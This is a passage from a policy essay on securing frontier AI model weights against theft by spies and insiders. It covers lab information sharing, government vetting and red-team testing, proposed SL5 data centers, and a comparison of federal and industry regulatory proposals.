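In October 2026, Trump also announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure (Geller, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, 2026). A month later, CISA was still missing from public discussion of the task force. Experts warned that its absence could hamper the task force's work with infrastructure companies (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). In November,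 the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). These reports would cover attacks that use AI, but not necessarily attacks on AI labs.

The labs' own arrangement comes closest to what weight security needs. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to share information. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, threats include attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, and members may share information about who might be behind these attempts and how they work. xAI was not a member when the others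 signed, so a method that spies had used against the members might still have worked against xAI. No independent evaluation of the exchange is public.

Labs also have information that the government needs. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, cites an AI-driven hacking campaign that Anthropic discovered through its own monitoring. A spy agency may not see such a campaign if the hackers rent the model like any other customer.

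### Sharing among a few rivals

Each lab would like to receive warnings without helping its competitors. But a thief who copies one lab's model may take business from all of them, so even a selfish lab has some reason to share its own warnings.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a lab blocks a new kind of intrusion, and that warning the other five leading labs would cut each one's chance of having its weights stolen by one percentage point. If a theft costs the victim $10 billion, the warning would save those labs $500 million in expected losses. If each theft would also cost the first lab $2 billion in sales, because the thief would compete with it too, the warning would save that lab an expected $100 million. It should share the warning as long as doing so costs less than that in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. But if a robbed lab's customers moved to its rivals instead, the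 first lab would gain sales from the thefts and have a financial reason to withhold the warning.

A lab loses little by sharing details of a failed attempt to steal its weights. Admitting that a theft succeeded could cost it far more than $100 million in lost customers and investors. Labs would therefore probably exchange attack methods fairly willingly but hide successful thefts. Anonymous reporting helps at FS-ISAC, but it would protect victims much less among six companies, because their engineers could often guess the victim from the systems involved. However, a small group can easily notice a member that takes information and gives none, and can stop sharing with it.

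This supports letting labs share attack methods voluntarily but legally requiring them to report successful thefts in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) similarly argues that information sharing and incident reporting serve different purposes, and that a single system for both could be "too broad to be actionable". An agency that received a theft report could warn other labs about the method without naming the victim, though they might still guess which lab it was.

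#### Antitrust law and distillation

Antitrust law is a weak excuse for not sharing warnings about attempts to steal weights. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects such exchanges while it remains in force. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That statement would still stand if the act expired, but it would not prevent a private lawsuit.

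Information about distillation is harder to share, although labs have strong reasons to cooperate, since an intermediary banned by one lab can open accounts at another. The labs exchange some information about distillation, but FDD (2026) reports that they remain cautious. An antitrust opinion does not cover sharing information that could reveal business details or affect prices, and tracking distillation may require labs to share large amounts of data about their users. Such data could show a competitor who a lab's best customers are and how much they use its models.

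The 2015 act may not cover all of this. It excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service, and some distillation fits that description fairly well. The act would more easily cover opening an account with stolen credentials. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but that he would "absolutely" add distillation when Congress updates the act.

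The labs would take a greater legal risk by agreeing to refuse the same customers than by exchanging technical information, because antitrust law treats a joint boycott by competitors much more severely. They can reduce the risk by sharing the signs of a distillation campaign, such as identical prompts from thousands of new accounts, and letting each lab decide which accounts to close.

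## What government can contribute directly

A government can offer five things that a lab cannot buy: intelligence about planned thefts, test attacks based on secret knowledge, background checks against its own files, experience with highly secure buildings, and retaliation. Labs can warn each other about attacks they have noticed, but they cannot read a foreign service's messages or check job applicants against secret government files. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

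### Intelligence about planned thefts

Mitch and colleagues sketch how intelligence agencies and AI labs could warn each other. An intelligence agency that learns of a campaign against AI labs writes an unclassified summary, and a single lead agency sends it to the labs. Each lab searches its systems for the signs it describes and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency removes the labs' names and returns the results to the intelligence agency, which gives more detail to the labs that found something.

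Experts interviewed in early 2025 were unimpressed by the information companies receive from the government. Some said it was irrelevant or unusable, and that companies had to deal with a confusing number of agencies. One industry expert thought the government shared too much technical data that companies could find themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. A lab deciding whether to pay for SL4 needs to know which states are trying to steal its weights and how hard they are trying.

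The Pentagon already exchanges classified threat information with defense contractors and analyzes malicious software for them at no charge. The law allows agencies to brief cleared staff at AI labs similarly, but does not require it. A 2015 directive requires American intelligence agencies to warn the intended victims of killings, serious injuries and kidnappings, but it does not cover planned thefts.

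Agencies also mostly find the threats they look for, so Mitch and colleagues recommend reviewing where threats to AI labs rank among national intelligence priorities. In July 2026, Defense One reported that recent executive orders had told the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from spies, but that there was no equivalent framework for AI.

### Test attacks by government hackers

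Private red teams usually work on a client for two or three months, but CISA's team once spent about eight months attacking a federal agency, imitating a state that wanted lasting access. Some government teams also know from classified reports how Chinese and Russian hackers operate, and they have experience with isolated networks like the ones labs would need for SL5. The NSA can test defense contractors' networks, and CISA offers free tests to private companies.

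Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, wants much harsher tests. In a plan that the think tank IFP published in August 2025, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack the most important AI systems every quarter. They would use previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would sometimes start with an employee's login to see what a disloyal insider could do.

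Testing six labs every quarter would require 24 operations a year. If each took three months, they would occupy six elite teams full-time. Government red teams already struggle to keep staff, and CISA's red team lost people to budget cuts in early 2025.

Attacking a lab's network is a crime unless the lab authorizes it, and the lab can't authorize an attack on its cloud provider's network, so the provider would have to agree too. Involving the CIA is harder because its founding law bars it from internal security functions. Labs may also hesitate to show their weaknesses to a government that could punish them. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the lab's defenders watch the attackers work.

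### Checking the staff

Mitch and colleagues describe three ways for the government to help a lab vet people.

| Method | What the government does | Can it cover foreign citizens? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance | Investigates the person fully, then keeps checking criminal, financial and terrorism databases | No | A backlog of investigations |
| Tailored check | Looks for particular risks, such as ties to a foreign intelligence service, and tells the lab what it found | Possibly | Agencies would need new legal authority |
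| Pass-fail screening | Compares names with security databases and gives the lab a simple answer | Possibly | Old or incomplete records can produce wrong answers |

The government already checks port workers' identities, criminal records and possible links to terrorism. Chemical plants also had to screen staff against a terrorism watchlist until the program lapsed in 2023, and the screening flagged at least ten people with suspected terrorist links. But such a watchlist would probably miss an engineer recruited by a spy agency.

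Nuclear power is a better precedent, and Nevo cites it too. Before someone can enter the sensitive parts of a plant alone, the operator checks their criminal record, work history and finances, and has a psychologist assess them. Supervisors then watch for worrying changes in behavior. The rules do not require American citizenship.

Continued attention to employees matters because people can change after a lab hires them. According to US prosecutors, the Google engineer who stole AI secrets joined the company in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so a check at hiring might have found nothing. Prosecutors also said a colleague scanned his badge at the office while he was in China. Comparing badge records with travel and login records could have exposed this without using any secret files.

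Even a good check will flag many innocent people, because spies are rare. Suppose two of a lab's 1,000 employees are spies, and a check detects half of all spies but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 20 innocent people. A lab that dismissed everyone flagged would seriously harm those innocent people and still employ the other spy. It would do better to investigate the people flagged and limit their access in the meantime.

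### How defense contractors share the work

Defense contracting combines several of these forms of help. A company needs a facility clearance to hold classified information, and it can get one only if a government agency or a cleared contractor sponsors it for a particular piece of work.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then investigates the company's owners, top executives and security officer. If foreign investors have too much influence, the company may have to put approved American citizens in charge of the classified work. It also has to run an insider-threat program and report suspicious approaches to its staff.

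The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency oversees about 12,500 cleared sites. Its inspectors interview employees, examine procedures and rate each site, and a company that fails badly can lose its clearance and its classified contracts. The Pentagon also stations staff inside contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* contrasts this arrangement with labs that police themselves.

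The clearance system slows hiring. In early 2025, most top secret clearances took about eight months, although Congress had set a goal in 2004 of 60 days. In rare cases, foreign citizens can receive a limited authorization, but never for top secret material. Classified work must also take place in approved rooms, and employees may see only what their task requires, which makes it harder for researchers to borrow ideas from other teams.

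These rules have not protected every valuable secret. In 2018, American officials said that Chinese government hackers had stolen 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare from a Navy contractor. The contractor had kept the data on an unclassified network, where weaker rules applied. A careless lab might store a checkpoint in a similar way.

The system also does not automatically apply to a lab's own models. Under the executive order on classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Putting commercial weights under the contractor rules would require either a contract that gave the government such control or a new law from Congress. Foreign ownership could also be a problem, since Anthropic's investors include the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar.

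### What vetting would mean for researchers born abroad

American AI depends heavily on immigrants. According to the think tank MacroPolo, 38% of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many immigrants later become citizens and can hold security clearances, but the clearance process examines relatives and contacts abroad, so they may wait longer or be denied.

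A lab cannot solve this by hiring only Americans for sensitive jobs. Federal law forbids discrimination based on national origin. It also generally forbids employers to reject permanent residents and refugees for not being citizens, unless a law, executive order or government contract requires it. The government would therefore have to impose any citizenship rule, and such rules can be disruptive. On 12 June 2026, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own employees, from its two newest models. Anthropic suspended access for all its customers because it could not easily comply any other way.

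A broad exclusion could also weaken security. Researchers who leave take what they know with them, and some would go to China. Suspicion also does harm. In 2022, the Justice Department ended a program against Chinese espionage after several cases against academics collapsed and critics accused it of treating people of Chinese origin as suspects. If a foreign service threatens a researcher's family, the researcher has to trust the lab enough to report it. Nevo proposes clear procedures for such reports and, eventually, protection for key staff.

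How a lab builds its systems determines how many people need strict vetting. If any of 1,000 researchers can copy the weights, the lab has to trust all of them. If the weights sit in an isolated enclave that only 30 people can enter, the others can use the model through a limited interface after a lighter check. Spending on isolation therefore also gives the lab more freedom in whom it hires.

### The SL5 sprint

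Nevo's quarterly attacks are part of a larger plan to make SL5 possible within two to three years. The White House would coordinate the work. Labs would not have to adopt the results immediately, since the aim is to have the tools ready in case a model becomes important enough to need them.

A leading lab can have billions of lines of code, far too many to check by hand. The NSA and CISA would give labs better methods for finding flaws, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools that replace unsafe code or prove that a program does only what it should. Agencies would also release some of the anti-tampering technology they have kept to themselves, trace where AI hardware comes from, and possibly stockpile critical parts.

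The most expensive part is the buildings, which the government would develop in three steps:

1. Agencies study whether they can convert existing sites, what a new one would need, and who has the legal authority to run it.
2. The Defense or Energy Department funds small pilot sites that can run models but not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a lab could move a model there if its importance became clear only after training.
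3. The government builds full-scale data centers at SL5 for "tens of billions" of dollars. It owns them, and private partners help to run them, much as contractors run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

The plan does not break that sum down. The sum presumably includes buildings and chips that a lab would have to buy anyway, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the security itself. Congress would also have to approve the money and decide which labs could use the sites.

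The schedule is a more serious problem. If the sprint began when Nevo proposed it, it would end between August 2027 and August 2028, after the point when Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate much of AI research. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, also forecasts that SL5 will arrive too late for that threshold unless something changes.

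So far, the most visible work has come from outside government. According to a profile of Thiergart by the research training program MATS, her team is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs, and more than 100 specialists have contributed, some from US intelligence agencies. A group like this can test designs, but it cannot release classified technology or direct the NSA to attack what it builds.

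The lack of a secure site may already matter. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause the work, though it is unclear whether all three did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. If a sufficiently secure site had existed, officials might have asked the labs to move the research there instead of pausing it.

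### Retaliation

US law makes it a crime for a lab to break into a foreign server to delete its stolen weights. Cyber Command could try, but it would have to find every copy. The government can also charge the thieves, sanction the companies that use the model, or cut off their supply of chips. A law signed in 2023 requires sanctions on foreigners responsible for significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security, and it would probably cover the theft of model weights.

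These threats have worked for a time. In 2014, the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and in 2015 it prepared sanctions. China then agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions over the next year, although the decline had started before the agreement. American officials later accused China of breaking it. *Andrew Lohn Testimony* (Lohn, 2026) reports less optimism today about Chinese restraint and says that Beijing seems to treat hacking as one of many ways to acquire American technology.

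Deterrence is weaker for weights than for most secrets. The thief may expect nobody to notice, and the government may be unable to prove its case in public without revealing how it knows. A state might also accept sanctions if it expects a stolen model to give it a decisive advantage.

### What the agencies do now

The government bodies that work most closely with labs mainly test models, not the defences around them. CAISI receives some models with weaker safeguards under its testing agreements, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a task force that CAISI leads, which includes the NSA and the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments.

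The NSA's AI Security Center works more directly on defense by sharing threat intelligence, testing networks and publishing advice on running AI systems securely. But it mainly serves defense contractors, so a lab's access to the government's best hackers can depend on whether it sells to the military. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models.

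The UK's AI Security Institute also concentrates on what models can do and how well their safeguards work. It replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in 2025, but a separate agency, the National Cyber Security Centre, gives British companies most of their official advice on network defence. No public record shows that any of the three bodies has tested a frontier lab's security by trying to steal its weights.

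### Agencies lose secrets too

Giving the government more information about labs creates more places to steal it from. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people, with details of their relatives, foreign contacts and debts. American officials blamed China. A foreign intelligence service could use similar files on AI researchers to decide whom to bribe or threaten.

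Later breaches exposed information that agencies held about others. In December 2024, the Treasury said Chinese state hackers had reached its employees' computers and unclassified documents through a software supplier. In 2025, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) disclosed that intruders had read officials' emails, some of which described the finances of the banks it supervised. The intruders had had access for more than a year, and JPMorgan temporarily stopped sending the OCC some information electronically.

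In 2017, unknown hackers published attack tools widely believed to be the NSA's, and Russia used one of them in the NotPetya cyberattack. Government testers who brought zero-days into a lab would be handling equally dangerous material.

Agencies can help labs without collecting much sensitive information. An agency that vets lab staff can give the lab a pass-fail answer without sending it the person's file, and security testers can leave their detailed findings on the lab's premises. Neither needs a copy of the weights. Vetting does require more collection, since someone in government must hold the records, but those files already exist for many people. A stolen inspection report would also be less damaging than stolen weights, because the lab can fix the weaknesses the report describes.

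### When help becomes control

A lab that depends on the government for its security may find it harder to refuse other demands. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. The June order against its newest models followed a disagreement over whether someone could bypass their safeguards. President Trump later said the company was no longer a security threat, but RUSI doubts that this will reassure labs when politics is so volatile.

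Neither measure depended on the government helping Anthropic with security, so a lab cannot escape this pressure by refusing help. But some kinds of help would add to it. If the government owned the data center, it would control who could enter it. It could also remove an engineer from a project by withdrawing a clearance, and judges have rarely reviewed the reasons for such withdrawals since a 1988 Supreme Court decision.

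Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. The June 2026 executive order disclaims any power to license models or require approval in advance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Yet VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime", but calls the cooperation on encryption smart and proactive. Lawmakers were already criticizing the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August, when Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) described secret safety measures.

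RUSI proposes a shared standard because a lab that negotiates alone has little power to refuse, and an agreed standard would strengthen every lab's position. It contrasts the American order's classified threshold with the EU's published powers to examine models. Congress could similarly write into law which labs qualify for security help, what testers may do with their findings, and how an employee can appeal a failed check. It could also forbid agencies from withdrawing that help over an unrelated dispute. A president could still pressure a lab in other ways, but could less easily do so by leaving its weights exposed to spies.

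## Complete proposals for AI compared

A law that gives labs government help also has to specify what the labs must do in return, who checks that they do it, and what happens if they refuse. Few proposals cover all of this. The most complete are the four designs that Mitch and colleagues published in 2025. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, the head of Google DeepMind and a group of House members made their own proposals, most of which cover testing models in more detail than protecting them.

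### RAND's four designs

| Design | Who it covers | Checks | Penalties | RAND's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI, a federal law | Developers of high-risk general-purpose models | Security plans, inspections, government test attacks, incident reports within 72 hours | Repair orders, fines, suspension, publicity | Security high, compliance high, burden high |
| SecureAI, a federal purchasing rule | Developers whose models federal agencies use | An outside assessor, regular scans, incident reports | Loss of authorization | Medium on all three |
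| FASSO, an industry certificate | Developers that join | Self-assessment, an outside audit, monitoring | Loss of the certificate, publicity | Security and compliance medium-low, burden low |
| Self-regulation with government collaboration | Developers that choose to cooperate | None required | None | Low on all three |

Under SAFE-AI, Congress would turn CAISI into a regulator. A five-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee its major decisions. CAISI would sort models by the amount of computing used to train them. For models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a lab would have to defend against attacks by nation-states and let government hackers test its defenses. For models between 10²³ and 10²⁶, it would need baseline controls and a yearly audit. For models below 10²³, it would have to register the model and certify its own compliance with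 the baseline.

These tiers also cover models well below the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations to train and would fall in the middle tier. Mitch and colleagues intend the law for selected labs with high-risk models, but their lowest tier has no lower limit. They also suggest the baseline could match SL3, which would be far too strict for a university's small language model.

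A lab that failed an inspection would first get a repair plan, with about 30 days to fix a critical failure and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, fines would range from $100,000 for gaps in paperwork to $10 million for repeatedly neglecting core controls. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and grow by, for instance, $5 million a day. Total fines could not exceed a fixed share of revenue, such as 2%. The regulator could also halt training or deployment.

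SecureAI would extend FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. Agencies can already use frontier models through approved clouds even if the lab does not apply the same controls to its own development systems, and SecureAI would close that gap. A model that handles personnel records would need SL1 to SL3, one that handles law enforcement data SL4, and one that handles secret intelligence SL5. Although SecureAI is voluntary, its highest standard would be stricter than that of SAFE-AI, which aims for SL3 to SL4. Mitch and colleagues still expect SAFE-AI to give more security overall, because a lab could avoid SecureAI by not selling to the government.

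FASSO would be a consortium in which labs and security specialists write the standards and government officials attend without a vote. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept its findings. The Frontier Model Forum could grow into such a body, though no organization of the necessary size exists yet.

The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements. They aren't fully consistent, since the study's detailed comparison describes the burden of the industry certificate as moderate. The high rating for SAFE-AI assumes that Congress would fund it properly. Health privacy regulators also have strong legal powers, but their investigative staff shrank by 30% between 2010 and 2023 while breaches rose sharply. FedRAMP has approved services so slowly that some agencies have used unapproved ones.

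### What labs and lawmakers propose

Anthropic's framework of June 2026 would cover any company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would need a security program to protect its weights, training systems and internal processes from outsiders and insiders. It would have to regularly hire or assign people to attack its defenses, then tell a federal agency what kinds of weaknesses they found and how far repairs had progressed. It would also have to report a theft of weights within 15 days even if nobody was hurt, which would fix the largest gap in California's SB 53.

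The framework says only that the security program should be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". It names no security level, and a lab and a regulator could disagree about what that requires. Anthropic's own scaling policy recommends security roughly at SL4 for the industry's most dangerous models, so the company could have named a level. The framework's proposed civil penalties cover missing evaluations, unpublished frameworks and unreported incidents, but not weak security.

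OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) devotes one sentence to requiring companies to protect "unreleased model weights" against hackers and insiders. Its reporting duty covers incidents "involving deployed models", so a lab might not have to report the theft of a model it had not yet released. Auditors would check each year whether a lab followed its own framework, and certified assessors would periodically examine the lab's security. CAISI would test the most capable models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the lab could release the model anyway.

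In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) objects that this rule binds labs least when the government is busiest, and would prefer to give CAISI a limited extension. In July, Lehane (2026) of OpenAI called for "strong security standards" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, but did not specify how strong they should be.

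In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a body to review frontier AI models, funded mostly by the industry. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. At first, labs would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, a frontier model from any country would have to pass the review before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body would encourage, but not require, labs to maintain strong cybersecurity and vet key staff.

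Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Hassabis and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI now roughly agree on outside testing and on a body that can limit access to dangerous systems. Their agreement covers the public release of models, but the weights may be stolen much earlier. Meta has been more skeptical. Mitch and colleagues cite its then chief AI scientist, who in 2023 called fears of societal threats from advanced AI "preposterously ridiculous".

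#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. Congress considered weight security in 2024 in the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which devoted a section to cybersecurity standards for frontier developers but did not pass. The main current bill is the FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced in July 2026. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

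Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the cybersecurity of their weights. They would also have to meet certain minimum requirements and pass a yearly compliance audit. Under Trahan's bill text, *The FRONTIER Act*, licensed outside organizations would also judge whether the very largest developers' frameworks are adequate. This is an advance on California's law, which requires no such judgment.

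The bill also has stronger penalties, with civil fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and up to $10 million per day for defying an emergency order, according to a summary by the website PolicyRisk. The theft of model weights would count as a critical safety incident. An earlier, broader draft would have told GAO to audit the security measures that protect model weights, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Such an audit could give the public its first official assessment of how well labs guard their weights.

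The proposals differ over state laws. OpenAI and the bill's sponsors want one national standard. Anthropic would let Congress override the states only with a federal regime at least as strong as the strictest measures in its framework. Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI objected similarly to the June draft in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), saying that a national standard should protect at least as much as the state laws it overrides. Khan points out that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI would need years to build the standards and find the assessors to replace them.

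### One lab with a security gap

Suppose a lab has $20 billion in revenue and defenses at SL3. It is about to finish a model that could automate much of AI research, and its safety team concludes that the model needs SL4. The upgrade would take a year. The lab wants to use the model internally immediately and start selling it in six months.

| Design | Who notices the gap | What someone can order | How soon | If the lab refuses |
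|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation with collaboration | The lab, or government testers it has invited | Nothing | When the lab chooses | Nothing happens |
| FASSO | An auditor, if the industry's standard requires SL4 | A repair plan | After the next audit | It loses its certificate, publicly |
| SecureAI | An assessor, if agencies want the model for sensitive work | Repairs before federal use | Before agencies start using the model | It loses federal business |
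| SAFE-AI | The regulator, from a security plan, inspection or test attack | Repairs, then a halt to training or deployment | About 30 days for a critical failure | Fines of up to $400 million, and suspension |
| Anthropic's framework | The lab's testers or an independent evaluator | Possibly a ban on releasing more models | After a report due every six months | The agency may have to sue |
| OpenAI's blueprint | An auditor or certified assessor | No specific repair | After a yearly audit or periodic assessment | Unspecified "enforceable consequences", if it broke a duty |
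| Hassabis's standards body | Probably nobody, since it tests models | Nothing on security at first | No deadline for security | Nothing at first |
| FRONTIER Act | A licensed assessor | Possibly an emergency order | After an assessment | Fines of $1 million to $10 million a day |

SAFE-AI would probably apply to the lab first, because its duty to keep out state attackers would already cover the lab's earlier models above 10²⁶ operations. Since those models and the new one would all exceed the threshold, the regulator could not use it to tell that the new model needed more protection, and someone would still have to test what that model could do.

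The 30-day repair deadline would also be unrealistic. The lab needs a year, so the regulator would have to extend the deadline or stop the lab from using the model. If it chose fines instead, $10 million plus $5 million a day would reach the $400 million cap after 78 days, and further delay would add nothing to the fine.

A suspension would not move the weights, so a more useful order would require the lab to delete spare copies, encrypt the rest and move them to offline storage until the upgrade was ready. The lab could probably do that in days. SAFE-AI's repair plans are broad enough to include such an order, but a law should provide for it explicitly.

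Losing authorization under SecureAI might hurt the lab more than SAFE-AI's fines. If federal agencies provided 5% of the lab's revenue, $1 billion a year in revenue would be at risk, though the lost profit would be smaller. But the lab could avoid seeking authorization for its new model by offering agencies an older one and keeping the new one for its own research. The body Hassabis proposes would also miss internal use, because it would review models shortly before release.

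Under Anthropic's framework, an evaluator might conclude that a model so easy to steal poses a serious risk of catastrophe. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases. But this power covers risks from models "as deployed", and the lab would argue that a theft that has not happened is not part of deployment. Anthropic also offers lawmakers a version in which the agency has to go to court. These limits guard against a vindictive regulator, which Anthropic has reason to fear after its disputes with the administration, but they would also leave the weights exposed during any legal fight.

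The FRONTIER Act's ordinary fine for a year-long violation would be at most $365 million, or 1.8% of the lab's revenue. Defying an emergency order for a year could cost ten times as much, $3.65 billion. That would get the board's attention, but it is less clear that officials could issue such an order over weak security alone, before any theft.

Under self-regulation, the security of model weights depends entirely on the lab's managers. If they choose good measures, they can start immediately, so a good law would still let labs go beyond the minimum without asking permission.

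### Where the grid and banks are good guides

Mitch and colleagues found that other industries adopted security rules for different reasons. The power grid and payment card networks needed them because one careless member could disrupt or discredit the rest, while nuclear and chemical plants needed them because outsiders would suffer most from a disaster. Both reasons apply to AI labs, though the first applies in a modified form. Spies can target the lab with the weakest security, even though breaking into it does not expose other labs' weights. This counts against designs that let the weakest lab opt out.

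The small number of labs makes bank supervision a better model than the grid's system of regional enforcers. FedRAMP relies on private assessors because there are too many cloud services for officials to examine. Khan points out that with about five frontier labs, government staff could do the assessments themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently than assessors paid by the labs. But nearly everyone qualified for the job has worked at one of those labs or may want to, so Khan recommends conflict-of-interest rules and a waiting period before officials join the industry.

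FINRA is a weaker precedent than it looks. It can discipline stockbrokers because federal law requires nearly all of them to join such a body, but Hassabis's version would start without that power. A federal appeals court also held in 2024 that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the government had reviewed the decision. An AI body that wanted to keep a model off the market might face the same challenge.

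AI also lacks much of the groundwork behind the rules for grids and banks. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for several of the most important measures, including close monitoring of access to weights, regular tests in which a developer tries to steal its own weights, and checks on investors. NIST has begun a pilot project to publish early drafts of AI standards faster, but an early draft could entrench a poor method before anyone knows a better one.

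The comparison with utilities fails most clearly on repair deadlines and foreign competition. A utility can usually take 90 days to repair a weakness without suffering harm. For a lab, even 30 days could give a patient thief time to copy the weights, so a repair order should take effect together with temporary protection for them. American labs also face Chinese competition that American utilities don't, since a customer in Ohio can download a Chinese model but can't buy power from a Chinese utility.

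### Lost speed

The strongest objection to a mandate is that it would slow American labs while Chinese labs worked without one. The effect on the American lead would depend on how much theft the mandate prevented.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs are nine months ahead and that a theft would wipe out the lead. With a 40% chance of theft, the expected lead is 5.4 months. A rule that cut the chance to 10% but delayed the labs by two months would raise the expected lead to 6.3 months. The rule would increase the expected lead as long as the delay was under three months. If it cut the chance of theft only to 30%, a six-week delay would reduce the expected lead.

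The speed objection is therefore persuasive against rules that require a lot of paperwork and stop few spies. It is weaker against isolation and hardware limits, if they work as well as their designers hope. Anthropic has already accepted one delay of more than a month, but repeating that delay with every model would soon add up to more than three months. This is another reason to reserve SL4 for models well ahead of anything public.

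Protecting the weights would also save less of the lead if China could catch up through distillation or stolen research ideas.

### Newcomers and incumbents

Critics also worry that large labs would welcome rules that small rivals can't afford. Start-ups with fewer than 50 employees already say that security requirements keep them out of defense contracting, according to Mitch and colleagues. One sponsor replies in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the FRONTIER Act covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. OpenAI makes the same argument, and Khan answers it by comparing the audits and tests to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it tries to join the leaders.

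Protecting a frontier model costs little compared with training it, so a company that can pay to train one can usually pay to protect it. SL4 could be an exception, because much of its cost is fixed. A secure building costs about the same whether the company using it earns $1 billion or $20 billion.

Anthropic's framework would exempt a lab with $200 million in revenue and a $600 million research budget even if it trained one of the best models in the world, which would make the lab an attractive target for spies. It would be safer to base coverage on a model's capability and help small labs meet the standard, for example by renting them space in a secure government data center of the kind Nevo proposes. The government already gives small defense contractors free advice and training when it cannot relax their security requirements.

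The large labs' influence over the rules may matter more than the cost. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the companies it measures to develop its methods for measuring AI progress. Khan accepts that the government needs the companies' expertise but wants the government to publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final say. These safeguards should also apply when the government decides which attackers a lab has to stop.

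### Labs that might leave

A lab could threaten to move abroad if American rules became too strict, but moving would be hard. It would need tens of thousands of advanced chips, whose export Washington can restrict, along with enough electricity to run them and researchers willing to relocate. A lab would gain little by moving to the EU, whose security duty already applies to any lab that sells a highly capable model there. Gulf states have money, energy and lighter rules, but Iran's attack on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates showed that a lab's facilities there could be attacked.

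Congress could also make access to the American market depend on security. Hassabis has proposed requiring frontier models from every country to pass a safety review before deployment in the United States, and lawmakers could add a check on how the developer stores its closed weights. That would remove most of the benefit of leaving the country for any lab that wanted American customers. The check would not help with Chinese open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights.

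A partial move is more likely. A lab could keep its offices in San Francisco and store a checkpoint in a country with weaker rules, perhaps only because computing is cheaper there. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would scrap the rule. A security law could address the problem more simply by making the company responsible for every copy of its weights, wherever the copy is and whoever owns the building.
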